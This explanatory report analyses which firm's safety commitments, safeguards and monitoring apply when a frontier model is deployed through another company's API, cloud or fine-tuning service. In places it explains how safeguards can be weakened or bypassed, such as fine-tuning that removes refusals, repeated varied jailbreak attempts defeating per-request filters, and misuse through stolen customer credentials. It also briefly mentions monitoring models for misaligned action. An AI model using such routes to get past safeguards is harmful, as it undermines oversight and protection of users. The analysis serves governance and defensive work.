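# Whose safety commitments apply when one firm deploys another firm's frontier model

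## The firms involved and the terms used

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as the leading versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. Training one costs more than most companies can spend, so a handful of firms train them and many others build on those models. The firm that trained the original model is its developer. A deploying firm is a different company that runs the model on its own servers, builds it into a product or trains it further. Hosts are deploying firms, mostly cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, that run other firms' models and sell access to them.

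Developers began publishing safety rules for their models in 2023, and lawmakers in the European Union, the United States and South Korea have since added legal duties. Most of these rules suit a company that both trains and sells a model. When two or three firms share the work, it is often unclear which one must test the model, watch for misuse and report an accident.

### An example: Siri and Gemini

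In January 2026 Apple and Google announced in a joint statement (Google, 2026) that the next models behind Apple's products, including the voice assistant Siri, would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". By June Apple was describing five models as "custom-built in collaboration with Google", all derived from a common foundation that it did not name. At a press talk covered in MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026), Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said that Apple uses none of the models Google deploys to its own customers. A colleague said that Apple had refined four of the five using Gemini's outputs. About the fifth and most capable, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, he said mainly that its quality is similar to Gemini's. NVIDIA, which supplies the chips for that model, credits Apple and Google jointly with building the model family.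 It is therefore hard to say who the developer is.

Apple says that in-house graders evaluated the models, native speakers tried to provoke harmful answers, and separate guardrail models cover different languages. Its June account mentions no tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Google DeepMind has a published framework for such tests, but the two companies did not say in their announcements whether Google had applied it to Apple's versions. Apple is not among the twelve companies with such a framework listed in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

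Apple can switch the models off. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that the company keeps complete control of the server software, even on Google's machines, and that Apple devices trust only software Apple has cryptographically approved. Google could presumably stop supplying the machines that run Cloud Pro, but the other four models would still work.

Reporting a failure is the hardest part. Apple promises that its servers never store user data or share it with anyone, including Apple. This strongly protects privacy, but it also leaves both companies without a record of conversations in which they might find misuse. A user or an outside researcher would probably be the first to notice a serious failure. Whether Apple or Google then had to tell a regulator could depend on which of them counts as the developer.

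### Five ways to deploy another firm's model

The simplest arrangement leaves the model on the developer's servers. The deploying firm's software sends each request there through an application programming interface (API) and receives an answer. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Excel and Microsoft's other office programs, works this way when it uses Claude. Directions on Microsoft (2026) notes that requests leave Microsoft's cloud for servers that Anthropic runs in Amazon or Google data centers. Microsoft formally treats Anthropic as a subprocessor, a supplier that handles customers' data under Microsoft's terms and oversight. Each customer's administrator can turn Claude off, and Microsoft leaves it off by default in the EU and the UK.

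A single brand can cover several arrangements. Microsoft normally runs OpenAI's models for Copilot, but since June 2026 OpenAI can also process some Copilot requests on its own servers, according to Berry (2026). Microsoft warns that the model provider, not Microsoft, controls how data is stored and processed for Claude Fable 5, an optional preview model in Copilot. When an office worker picks a different model from the same menu, the responsible company may therefore change.

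Under cloud hosting, the developer gives the cloud provider a copy of the model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, went on sale through Amazon's Bedrock service on September 8, 2026 (AWS, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). According to *Data protection*, a page of AWS's Bedrock documentation, Amazon copies the developer's software after delivery into accounts that the Bedrock team owns, one for each developer in each region. Developers cannot enter those accounts, so they cannot see logs, prompts or answers. Three firms are usually involved, because Amazon's customer is typically another company with its own product and users.

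A developer can also make or adapt a model for one client to run under the client's control. Apple's models are the closest public example, though an imperfect one. Two of them run on the user's device and two on Apple's servers. Cloud Pro runs on NVIDIA chips in a sealed environment inside Google's data centers. If that environment works as Apple describes, Google can't read the data passing through its machines.

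A deploying firm can change the model itself through the developer's fine-tuning service. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. The firm uploads sample requests paired with the answers it wants, and the service adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, until its predictions come closer to those answers. Google Cloud sells this service for Gemini. *Mastering Model Adaptation* (Brown, 2026) suggests fine-tuning for firms whose answers must follow a house style or fit an unusual data format every time. OpenAI is leaving this business. It closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers have until January 6, 2027 to start new training jobs, according to an email quoted on its user forum in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Models they have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires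 the base model.

Finally, some developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Google does this with its Gemma family, and *End-to-end guide*, a tutorial on Google's developer forum, explains how to train the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 further and deploy the result. The tutorial uses Google's cloud, but a firm could follow the same steps on its own hardware without Google knowing. Gemma 4 is not a frontier model, but the procedure for a more capable model with downloadable weights is much the same, though more expensive.

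### Four kinds of control

Contracts vary, but the usual division of control looks like this.

| Arrangement | Who controls the weights | Who sees the traffic | Who can change the model | Who knows the end user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's API | Developer | Developer and deploying firm | Developer | Deploying firm |
| Cloud hosting | Host, which holds a copy | Host's customer, and the host if it keeps logs; the developer only for certain models | Developer, by delivering a new version to the host | Host's customer |
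| Custom model on the client's servers | Deploying firm | Deploying firm (in Apple's design, nobody keeps it) | Deploying firm, perhaps with the developer's help | Deploying firm |
| Fine-tuning through the developer's service | Developer | Developer and deploying firm | Both, within limits the developer sets | Deploying firm |
| Downloaded weights | Anyone with a copy | Deploying firm | Deploying firm | Deploying firm |

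Control of the weights largely decides who can withdraw a model. On June 12, 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon, and to comply, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains, the company had to disable both models for every customer. On its own servers Anthropic could do this alone. On Bedrock, where developers cannot enter the accounts that hold their models, it presumably needed Amazon to act. Had Anthropic published the weights, nobody could have carried out the order in full. (Fable 5 has since returned to general sale.)

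Traffic is a more active subject of commercial dispute. Some misuse is visible only across many requests, so a developer needs stored records to catch it. Anthropic therefore requires at least 30 days' retention by default for its most capable models, which since November have included Claude Fable 5.2. The rule also applies on other companies' clouds. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states, "These policies follow the model." This was a change for Amazon's customers. InfoQ (2026) noted that model developers had never seen the data sent to earlier Bedrock models, and that this guarantee had gotten the service through many companies' legal and procurement reviews. Under the settings described in AWS's *Data retention*, a customer who will not let Amazon share prompts and answers with Anthropic normally cannot use Fable 5.

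Customers in regulated industries objected, and Anthropic has since offered a compromise. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the records can stay in the customer's cloud account. Anthropic's automated monitoring scans them and sends any warning to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. This may satisfy a bank's lawyers, but it also moves human review of a suspected attack from the developer to the deploying firm, which matters a good deal if the law requires the developer to report the attack.

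Firms that modify a model can make it more capable or damage its safety features. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, warns that rules aimed only at the original developer can therefore become ineffective. The paper does not conclude that every firm that modifies a model needs direct regulation. These firms are numerous and varied, and it expects that regulators will have to make original developers reduce the risk, for instance by restricting which modifications they allow. A developer can restrict modifications made through its own tuning service, but it has little control over downloaded weights beyond the safeguards it builds in before release.

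The deploying firm usually knows who the end users are, and some firms don't want to share that information with the developer. Cognition, which sells AI software engineers built partly on Claude, welcomed Anthropic's compromise because customer data and identities "never leave our side". Without this information, a developer may be unable to tell whether a suspicious pattern comes from a criminal or a hired security tester.

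*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes the same split in legal terms. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use the models. Firms that adapt a model know the setting it will be used in, but they are often smaller and less technically able, with exceptions such as Apple and Microsoft. The paper draws on an argument by the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor that it makes sense to hold a party accountable only if it both knows about a risk and can control it. API access divides that knowledge and control between firms, because the developer can change the model while the deploying firm knows what it is for. A firm that downloads the weights comes closer to having both, since it controls the model and its use, but it did not train the model and may know little about how it fails.

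### Basic terms

A frontier safety framework is a company's published rules for testing its models for dangerous capabilities and responding to any it finds. METR compared twelve of these frameworks in December 2025, including those of Microsoft and Amazon, which also host other firms' models. Some of the frameworks have changed since then. The wording of a host's framework determines whether it covers the other firms' models.

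Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger protection. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for example, if it could meaningfully help someone with only basic training create a known biological threat. Before releasing a model, the company tries to draw out its full capabilities in tests and compares the results with the threshold. If the model has reached it, the company must add adequate safeguards before release.

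A safeguard is any measure that reduces misuse or harm. Some safeguards are part of the model. For example, a developer can train it to refuse certain requests, and copies of the weights keep that training, although later fine-tuning may weaken it. Other safeguards are outside the model, such as filters on inputs and outputs or identity checks on new accounts. A copy of the weights does not include these, so whoever runs the model has to supply them.

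Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb is that it equals six times the number of parameters (the individual weights) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^25 FLOP, the level above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Lawmakers like the measure because a company can estimate it before training starts. It is a much rougher guide to the risk from fine-tuning, where a small amount of compute can remove a safeguard.

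The word "deployer" has more than one meaning. In ordinary speech, a company that puts someone else's model into a product deploys it. The EU's AI Act uses the word for a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional capacity. If a law firm's staff draft letters with Copilot, the deployer under the Act is the law firm, while Microsoft, which offers the system, has a different legal role with different duties. Reed and colleagues call the Act's vocabulary unhelpful and use "deployer" for the companies between developer and user, so their "user" is the Act's "deployer". A reader who misses this difference between the paper and the Act could easily assign Microsoft's duties to the law firm.

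## What company safety frameworks say about models deployed by other firms

Anthropic and Microsoft both have frontier safety frameworks. When an office worker uses Claude in Microsoft's Copilot, Anthropic's framework applies because Anthropic trained the model. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) mostly doesn't, because it "governs first party frontier model development", meaning models Microsoft makes itself. Other companies similarly write rules for the models they train and say little about the products other firms make from them.

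### Which models each framework covers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months on "the risks of Anthropic's models and actions", covering every publicly deployed model. The policy makes no exception for models sold through Amazon or built into Copilot, so it applies to Claude wherever customers use it. But Anthropic doesn't promise to examine those products separately. The closest thing to a rule about partners is that the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who carries out the policy, reviews "major contracts (e.g., deployment partnerships)" for consistency with it. This review could be a strong check or a formality, because the policy sets no minimum terms for such contracts.

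OpenAI has two overlapping documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to "any new or updated deployment" that might plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless existing safeguards already address the risk. Its examples include switching on fine-tuning for customers and releasing a model's weights, so an unchanged model can need a new assessment when OpenAI offers it in a new way. In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with laws in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) calls the older document the foundation of its approach. The newer one covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and it gives examples of events that could require an updated risk report. One is a riskier use of the model or riskier "integrations into OpenAI's systems". The examples do not include integration into Microsoft's systems.

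xAI (2026) uses nearly the same wording about integrations into its own systems. Its framework covers its own frontier models, such as Grok. It does mention other firms in one place: reports of incidents may come from "downstream modifiers" and "downstream providers", which are EU terms for firms that alter a model or build it into a system. (The company became SpaceXAI in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026), but the framework predates the change.)

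Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines external deployment most clearly, as any release "to entities outside of Google". The definition therefore covers giving a model to a single corporate client as well as launching it publicly. Google assesses a new frontier model's dangerous capabilities before its first external deployment.

Apple's Siri models are hard to classify even under this definition. If Google trained one of them, giving it to Apple was an external deployment. But Google treats two versions as the same model only if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same original training run. Apple used Gemini's outputs to refine four of its models, which suggests that these learned from Gemini but are not versions of it. Google's tests of Gemini would not automatically count for such a model. If the model is also well below Google's frontier, the framework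 may not require Google to test it separately. Google can also skip the full assessment for a small, private release to a particular organization if an internal body accepts the remaining risk. A model made for Apple is private in a sense, but Siri has a large audience.

The main duty in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is to publish a preparedness report for each frontier model Meta releases, whether or not anyone can download the weights. The report sets out Meta's tests, safeguards and reasoning. Meta updates it if it later gives users more freedom with the model, for example by releasing weights it had withheld.

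| Company | Models covered | Its own models in other firms' products | Other firms' models | What triggers new testing or a new report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All its publicly deployed models and some internal ones | Covered as deployed models; an officer reviews major partnership contracts | No clause | Public release of a significantly more capable model; a Risk Report every 3–6 months in any case |
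| OpenAI | Its frontier models and major agents | No clause on partners' products | No clause | New frontier model; enabling fine-tuning; releasing weights; major new features; unexpected jump in capability |
| Google DeepMind | Google's frontier models | Any release outside Google counts as external deployment; no clause on what the recipient builds | No clause | First external deployment; a later version whose new capabilities could undermine the earlier risk assessment |
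| Microsoft | Its own frontier models | Gives documentation to firms that build on them and expects those firms to test further | Only after very large-scale fine-tuning by Microsoft | Large-scale fine-tuning; a material change in risk; a check at least every six months |
| Meta | Its closed and open frontier releases | Guidance for firms that deploy them | Reports are tied to Meta's own releases | New model; large increase in compute; new tools or abilities that materially raise capability; move to open release |
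| xAI | Its frontier models, such as Grok | Accepts incident reports from other firms | No clause | Updated model; serious incident; riskier integration into xAI's own systems; full assessment at least yearly |

Amazon sells many other companies' models through its Bedrock service, but its safety framework is limited to "frontier models developed by Amazon". Amazon calls itself "both a developer and deployer of AI" in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a report published through the OECD, but the report concentrates on its own Nova models. Bedrock customers can switch among Nova, Claude and GPT-6 Astra, and Amazon's safety framework covers only Nova.

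Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, pays more attention to its customers' products. Cohere (2025) says it identifies and assesses risks in the context of its customers' specific uses as well as its own. This is sensible because its models mostly reach people through other firms. But the approach depends on Cohere knowing what those uses are, and it also sells versions that it cannot observe once a customer has installed them.

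### When a host's framework reaches another firm's model

Microsoft is the only company in the table with an explicit rule for other firms' models. When it "substantially" fine-tunes a model, using more than a third of the compute used to train the original, it runs an initial screening with tests of general abilities such as reasoning and software engineering. If Microsoft doesn't know how much compute another firm used to train the original, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

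This is an enormous amount of fine-tuning. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token of training data:

- To reach the threshold, Microsoft would have to train the model on about 5.6 trillion tokens.
- Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens, which is already a lot of examples of a house style, would take 6 × 10^19 FLOP. That is less than one fifty-thousandth of the threshold.

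The rule would therefore apply if Microsoft took another company's model and kept training it on a vast scale. It would exclude nearly all ordinary customization, including the small amounts of training that can weaken a model's refusals. According to Microsoft's change log, the company was aligning the framework's scope with new regulations, so it probably based the number more on the law than on evidence about how much fine-tuning is dangerous.

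Microsoft also repeats a model's full assessment if there is a material change in risk, such as fine-tuning that might affect dangerous capabilities or a decision to let customers fine-tune the model. This rule has no compute threshold, so smaller changes can trigger it. But it only applies to models that have already had a full assessment, and a model that Microsoft merely hosts normally never gets one.

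Microsoft's framework is somewhat ambiguous about whether it covers other firms' models. Microsoft also promises the initial screening for "any model that is in scope for frontier model requirements" under laws such as the EU AI Act, without saying whose model, so read alone, the promise could include Claude. But Microsoft twice describes the framework as governing first-party development, and a separate clause for third-party fine-tuning would be largely redundant if the framework already covered every hosted model.

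Hosted models do come under other Microsoft rules. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a Responsible AI Standard for the models, platforms and applications that the company develops and deploys. Lagonsin (2026), in *Microsoft expands AI oversight in 2026 transparency report*, notes that the requirements now depend partly on whether Microsoft built the product or only deploys it. For a company buying Copilot, this standard may matter more than the frontier framework. But the framework contains the thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks, and the promise to pause a model's release if Microsoft can't reduce those risks enough. Customers can't assume that a hosted model has passed the framework's tests.

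### Firms without a framework, and joint pledges

METR's comparison covers twelve companies that it describes as AI developers, and Apple is not among them. Microsoft and Amazon qualify because they train advanced models as well as host them. Large companies that only build on other firms' models generally have no safety framework, and the industry has not expected them to write one. They may still test their products carefully, as Apple does for harmful answers in several languages, but they usually lack a public statement of which dangerous abilities they look for and what they would do if they found them.

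Companies have also made joint commitments with governments present. The best known are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, often called the Seoul commitments. Microsoft traces its framework to these voluntary commitments, which it made along with fifteen other companies, and Amazon cites them too. Both companies host other firms' models, but each responded with a framework for its own. Nothing in either framework suggests that the commitments extend to the rest of the company's catalog.

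### From capability threshold to finished product

Before a software company uses another firm's frontier model to build a product such as a laboratory assistant for chemists, the developer tests a different version of the model from the one customers will get. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests, because refusals would hide what the model can do. It also uses the highest settings and the best available scaffolding, which is software that lets a model plan, use tools and check its work. Meta typically tests a version without its safety measures. Microsoft may fine-tune the model for the dangerous task or have several copies work together.

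These methods make the developer's test relevant to other firms' products, because a model that can't help make a weapon under such favorable conditions is unlikely to be able to in an ordinary office program. Google DeepMind also tries to assess "the capabilities of systems that will likely be produced with the model". But it has to predict those systems, and the laboratory assistant might have a private database of chemical reactions or control of a robot that the developer never tried. OpenAI accepts this limit in principle and treats any single round of tests as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

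Next, the developer decides whether the model has reached a threshold and whether its safeguards are adequate. The decision-makers vary:

- At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership accepts or rejects it. A committee of the board oversees the process.
- At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The board and a separate trust must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as risky.
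- At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides.
- At Microsoft, the executives in charge of AI governance decide, or people they delegate to.
- At Google DeepMind, the decision belongs to "the appropriate governance function", which the framework does not identify.

None of these procedures gives a deploying firm a vote, even one that will bring the model to far more people than the developer does. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticizes company frameworks more generally, concluding that they "have weak teeth" and that some lack independent audits or clear authority to decide. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version of Google's framework, describes the framework's governance section as thin. As a result, a deploying firm that disagrees with Google's decision can't tell from the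 framework who made it.

Firms also can't adopt each other's results directly, because their thresholds differ. OpenAI's "High" level for biology covers help to people with only basic training. Microsoft's "high" level covers meaningful help to a person with, for example, a science or engineering education, and its "critical" level covers greatly lowering the barriers for a low-skilled person. A model that OpenAI rates High could therefore be either high or critical at Microsoft, which requires more security for critical models. To apply its own framework to a hosted OpenAI model, Microsoft would probably need the detailed results, not just the rating.

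Some thresholds take little account of what happens at a deploying firm. Developers want to know when AI starts automating AI research, since this could make capabilities grow very quickly. One of Anthropic's two tests is whether its models could replace all of its own research scientists and engineers. Google's threshold refers to teams of researchers "at Google", and OpenAI compares a model's effect with giving each of its own researchers a capable assistant. Google says it does not expect other groups to put significantly more effort into this research than it does. That seems reasonable for most customers, but it is less reassuring when the customer is a large technology company with its own AI laboratory, which might use the model in ways the developer has not tried.

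Developers differ in what they tell the firms that deploy their models. Microsoft makes the most specific promise, though only for its own models. It provides documentation with a summary of the test results, the model's limitations and the prohibited uses, and it suggests tests for the finished system. Meta offers a Developer Use Guide in addition to its public reports. OpenAI publishes its test results and reasoning for major deployments, but may shorten them to protect safety or trade secrets. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports with some passages removed. It gives the complete version to at least 200 employees but makes no similar promise to the companies that sell Claude.

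Google DeepMind's main disclosure promise is to governments. If a model reaches a critical level and poses a material risk that Google has not mitigated, Google aims to inform the appropriate authorities. It "may also consider" informing other organizations. A company such as Apple can presumably negotiate for more disclosure, but a small software company has less bargaining power and may have to rely on public information.

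The last step is to test the laboratory assistant itself, with its database, instructions and filters in place. The frameworks mostly leave this to the software company. Microsoft says that whoever integrates and deploys the model will probably need to evaluate some remaining risks further. It gives bias and discrimination as examples, and these depend heavily on the product. But a product can also affect the more extreme risks. For example, the developer might have relied on a filter that the software company replaces, or assumed that the model would have no access to laboratory equipment.

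A developer's own products can get closer attention than products other firms build from its models. Meta requires a risk review for new launches across the company, so if Meta built the assistant, someone would have to approve the whole product. If another firm built it from the same model, the product would get whatever review that firm has.

### What developers can control

Developers can reasonably defend these limits by arguing that a framework can only govern what its author controls. Anthropic can decide how to train Claude, but it does not write Microsoft's software. The range of possible applications is also too large for a developer to anticipate comprehensively, as xAI says at the start of its framework.

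The argument is strongest when the developer has given up control. Cohere's *Private deployments* describes a service in which the customer runs the model in its own cloud or on its own machines, which may have no outside connection. Cohere says it has "zero access to the data you process", so it could not promise to watch for misuse without changing the product. A developer also could not promise to watch for misuse of downloaded weights, since it usually doesn't know who has them.

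Even then, the developer decides whether to hand over the model, and some frameworks sensibly call for checks at that point. OpenAI treats the release of weights as a reason for a new assessment and says the tests should then include fine-tuning, since anyone who downloads the model could fine-tune it. Google leaves itself more discretion and may accept lower security for a model's weights, even above a critical threshold, if it judges that the benefits of releasing them outweigh the risks.

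The defense is weaker for a model that stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can see requests, change the safeguards and cut off a customer. The developer could also require a partner to share test results before using a model that has reached a high threshold. Checking every small customer's product this way would be expensive, but checking the few that reach tens of millions of people would not be. Anthropic already reviews its major partnership contracts, and its data-retention rule for its most capable models applies on other companies' clouds. A developer with a popular enough model can therefore attach conditions to its use, but the frameworks don't commit any of the developers to requiring a safety test of the finished product.

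Developers also keep control of models customized through their fine-tuning services, but promise little about them. Letting customers fine-tune an OpenAI model may trigger a new assessment of the model and its safeguards, but OpenAI's framework doesn't require one for each version a customer creates. Under the framework, models that OpenAI itself fine-tunes ordinarily need no extra safety measures if the original was below the High threshold and there is no reason to suspect a significant increase in capability. The lack of a requirement to assess every customer version is understandable, since thousands of customers may make small changes and most will be harmless. But the developer stores and runs these models, so it could test at least a sample, or all those trained on biology or hacking.

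The argument also applies to hosts. On Bedrock, Amazon rather than the developer controls the stored copies of other companies' models. If control determines what a framework should cover, Amazon's framework should cover those models in some way. Amazon could fairly answer that it didn't train them, that it may not have the non-refusing versions needed for good capability tests, and that repeating each developer's tests would waste effort. These are good reasons for a host to rely on the developer's capability results, provided it can see them.

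A host's safety framework should cover other developers' models at least in part, because the host has duties that nobody else can perform, such as protecting its copy of the weights from theft. Microsoft's framework sets the level of protection according to the model's risk score. A high score requires defenses against most criminal groups, and a critical score requires the strongest defenses available. A hosted model from another developer would normally have no score, so its protection would depend on Microsoft's general security rules and whatever the developer negotiated.

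## How a developer's safeguards carry over into another firm's product

Suppose a small software company sells a coding assistant to banks, and the assistant sends each question to a frontier model through the developer's API. An engineer at one bank finds a flaw in the bank's server software and, to persuade a manager to pay for the repair, asks the assistant for a working exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. The engineer has a good reason, but a criminal could type the same words. The software company knows who is asking and the developer knows what attacks on its model usually look like, but neither has both kinds of information unless the other shares some.

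### One request and its answer

The software company acts first. It knows from the login which bank the engineer works for, and it can see the whole conversation. It also writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that go to the model with every request, and may run its own filter. These choices can make the model safer or less safe. Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, put together 1,600 basic hostile prompts and 33,600 more elaborate ones to test two public-facing chatbots for Singapore's government technology agency. The chatbots responded quite differently because of their configuration and context. The paper also cites research in which adding document search or making small changes to a system prompt made models less safe. The developer can't test for these effects in advance because it doesn't have the software company's prompt or documents.

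The request then goes to the developer, which knows the software company as a customer but doesn't know who the engineer is. OpenAI recommends, but doesn't require, that firms attach a safety identifier, a code that stays the same for each end user. It advises them to create the code by hashing an email address or internal user ID, which turns it into a string that doesn't show the original. OpenAI can then tell that twenty requests came from one person without learning the person's name. Identifiers also benefit the firm, because they allow OpenAI to suspend a single user. If a firm sends no identifiers and its traffic includes too many suspicious hacking requests, OpenAI may temporarily suspend the whole firm's access to the models concerned.

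The identifier that a software company sends OpenAI for each user doesn't carry over between OpenAI's different APIs or between sessions, so the company has to send it again each time. Some firms reach OpenAI through a gateway, a service that forwards requests to many developers' models. Customers of Vercel's gateway put the identifier in a gateway setting so that it reaches OpenAI. A blocked user can come back under a new account unless the software company prevents it. Someone who uses two companies' products will normally have two unconnected identifiers, so one determined attacker may look like two mildly suspicious users. OpenAI says it currently can't unblock an individual identifier, so a user blocked by mistake would stay blocked under that identifier.

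The developer's classifiers, programs that sort text by type and level of risk, examine each request as it arrives. They need the text only for a moment, so they work even if the developer stores nothing. If the risk looks high, OpenAI may hold back the answer while it runs more checks, and may suggest that the user retry with a faster but less capable model. Anthropic makes a similar switch automatically for some biology questions. This happened too often on harmless questions, and according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update cut the number of switches by about 85% in the company's tests. Both the unnecessary switches and the update would have affected a health product that another firm built on Fable 5.

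If the request passes, the model itself may still refuse. Refusal training matters more as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the level above High. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without human direction at every stage. Before releasing it, OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably, added protections against misuse, and set up monitoring that can stop unauthorized activity.

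Safeguards outside the model can greatly change what it will do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two configurations. Fable, which is on general sale, has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. Mythos is available only to approved partners. Because the underlying model is the same, a company that holds the weights of one essentially holds the other.

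The answer passes through the same kind of filter. For Astra, OpenAI also monitors for signs that the model is acting against the intentions of the people using it, which is called misalignment. This check runs separately from the reply, so an alert may come after the engineer has the answer. This monitoring is more useful for an agent that works for hours than for a single question.

### Permission for cyber and biology work

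The engineer's request will probably fail at one of these checks. Developers offer trusted-access programs that relax the safeguards on one kind of work for people they have verified. These programs help a bank that uses a model directly, but they work less well when the bank reaches the model through another company's product.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels:

- Defense Access covers work such as analyzing malware and confirming that a flaw is real. Individuals can apply.
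- Red Team Access covers authorized break-in tests and exploit development. It is for organizations only, with up to 75 approved users.
- Specialized Access covers high-risk tests of systems such as power grids, with up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government.

Approval normally covers only a company's work on its own systems, so the software company could get approval to test its own code but couldn't pass the extra ability on to the bank. Anthropic accepts applications for managed services, in which a security firm's staff use Claude and give the client finished, reviewed work. It also accepts some defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. A product whose customers can prompt the model, such as a coding assistant, can't yet get approval. However, the bank may be able to apply for itself and link its account on the software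 company's platform. Anthropic then verifies the organization that wants the exploit, which seems more sensible than asking the software company to vouch for every customer.

OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two levels, Blue and Red. GPT-6.2 Astra is less likely to refuse a request only if the organization has Red approval and has switched it on for that request. OpenAI forbids approved organizations to extend Daybreak to their customers or to "downstream product traffic", and refers firms with such products to a separate partner program. Without this rule, one approved company could supply unrestricted hacking help to others. The rule also means that a legitimate customer may find the same model less useful inside a specialist product than when buying it directly.

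Biology programs require customers to do more monitoring. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The terms also mention controls against misuse by insiders and a named person who oversees access. The customer must report any suspected or actual misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI can therefore learn of problems it might never find in the traffic, such as a researcher sharing a password, but only if the customer notices them and is willing to report them.

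### The same request under four arrangements

If the software company used a different arrangement, the engineer would notice little difference, but other companies would run most of the safeguards.

| Safeguard | Developer's API | Cloud hosting | Licensed weights on the firm's own servers | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | In the model | In the model | In the model, unless later training weakens it | In the model until someone trains it away |
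| Filters on requests and answers | Developer, plus any the deploying firm adds | Host and developer, depending on the model | Deploying firm | Deploying firm, if it installs any |
| Knowledge of the end user | Deploying firm; developer may get an identifier | Host's customer | Deploying firm | Deploying firm |
| Account checks | Developer checks the deploying firm | Host checks its customer; developer checks applicants for trusted access | Developer can check the firm before delivery | None by the developer |
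| Stored logs | Developer, for 30 days by default | Host, for up to 30 days for some models | Deploying firm decides | Deploying firm decides |
| Trusted access | Developer grants it | Developer grants it to a linked cloud account | License terms | Developer has no means to enforce it |

Under cloud hosting, the model still refuses as the developer trained it to, but the developer can't simply monitor how it is used. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, in the edition for Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, Amazon treats OpenAI's proprietary models differently from Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. For the OpenAI models it keeps only traffic that a classifier has flagged, while for the Claude models it keeps all traffic for up to 30 days. This matters if an attacker splits a job into harmless-looking pieces. If none of them is flagged, Amazon would have no record of them for an OpenAI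 model, but could still put them together for Fable.

When a firm licenses a model's weights, users' requests may never leave the firm's own servers, so the developer may not see them. A careful bank might monitor its staff more closely than any AI developer would, and it would certainly know more about them. The developer would have to rely on its choice of customer and the license terms.

The safeguards trained into an open-weight model may not survive further training by the firm that deploys it. In a late-2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards, which are designed to withstand such training, in the open models it listed from Meta, OpenAI, Google and four other companies. The deploying firm can add a filter such as Meta's Llama Guard. Goh and colleagues find such filters useful for catching plainly unsafe answers, but less useful for enforcing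 rules specific to a product. For example, a filter might pass a kind and sensible answer about self-harm from a refund chatbot that isn't meant to discuss the subject.

### Customers who want nothing stored

Developers want logs because a filter that checks one request at a time is weak against repeated attempts. If a filter stops 99.5% of attempts to get a forbidden answer, and an attacker sends 300 slightly different versions of the request, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.995^300, or about 78%, assuming the attempts are independent. Anyone with a log of the requests would notice the pattern long before the last attempt.

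Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this sort of attack as one reason for the company's 30-day rule. It also cites espionage and extortion campaigns, because each step may look like ordinary office work. Anthropic also reports attempted misuse involving credentials stolen from business customers. Checking the account doesn't detect this, because the account is genuine and only the way it is used has changed.

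Many customers still want zero data retention, under which the developer deletes prompts and answers once it has processed a request. Banks, hospitals and law firms, for example, handle information they may not be allowed to show outsiders. Anthropic says none of its staff can read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can see flagged ones, and a tamper-proof record shows each time they do. Even that limited access may be unacceptable to a law firm with privileged documents.

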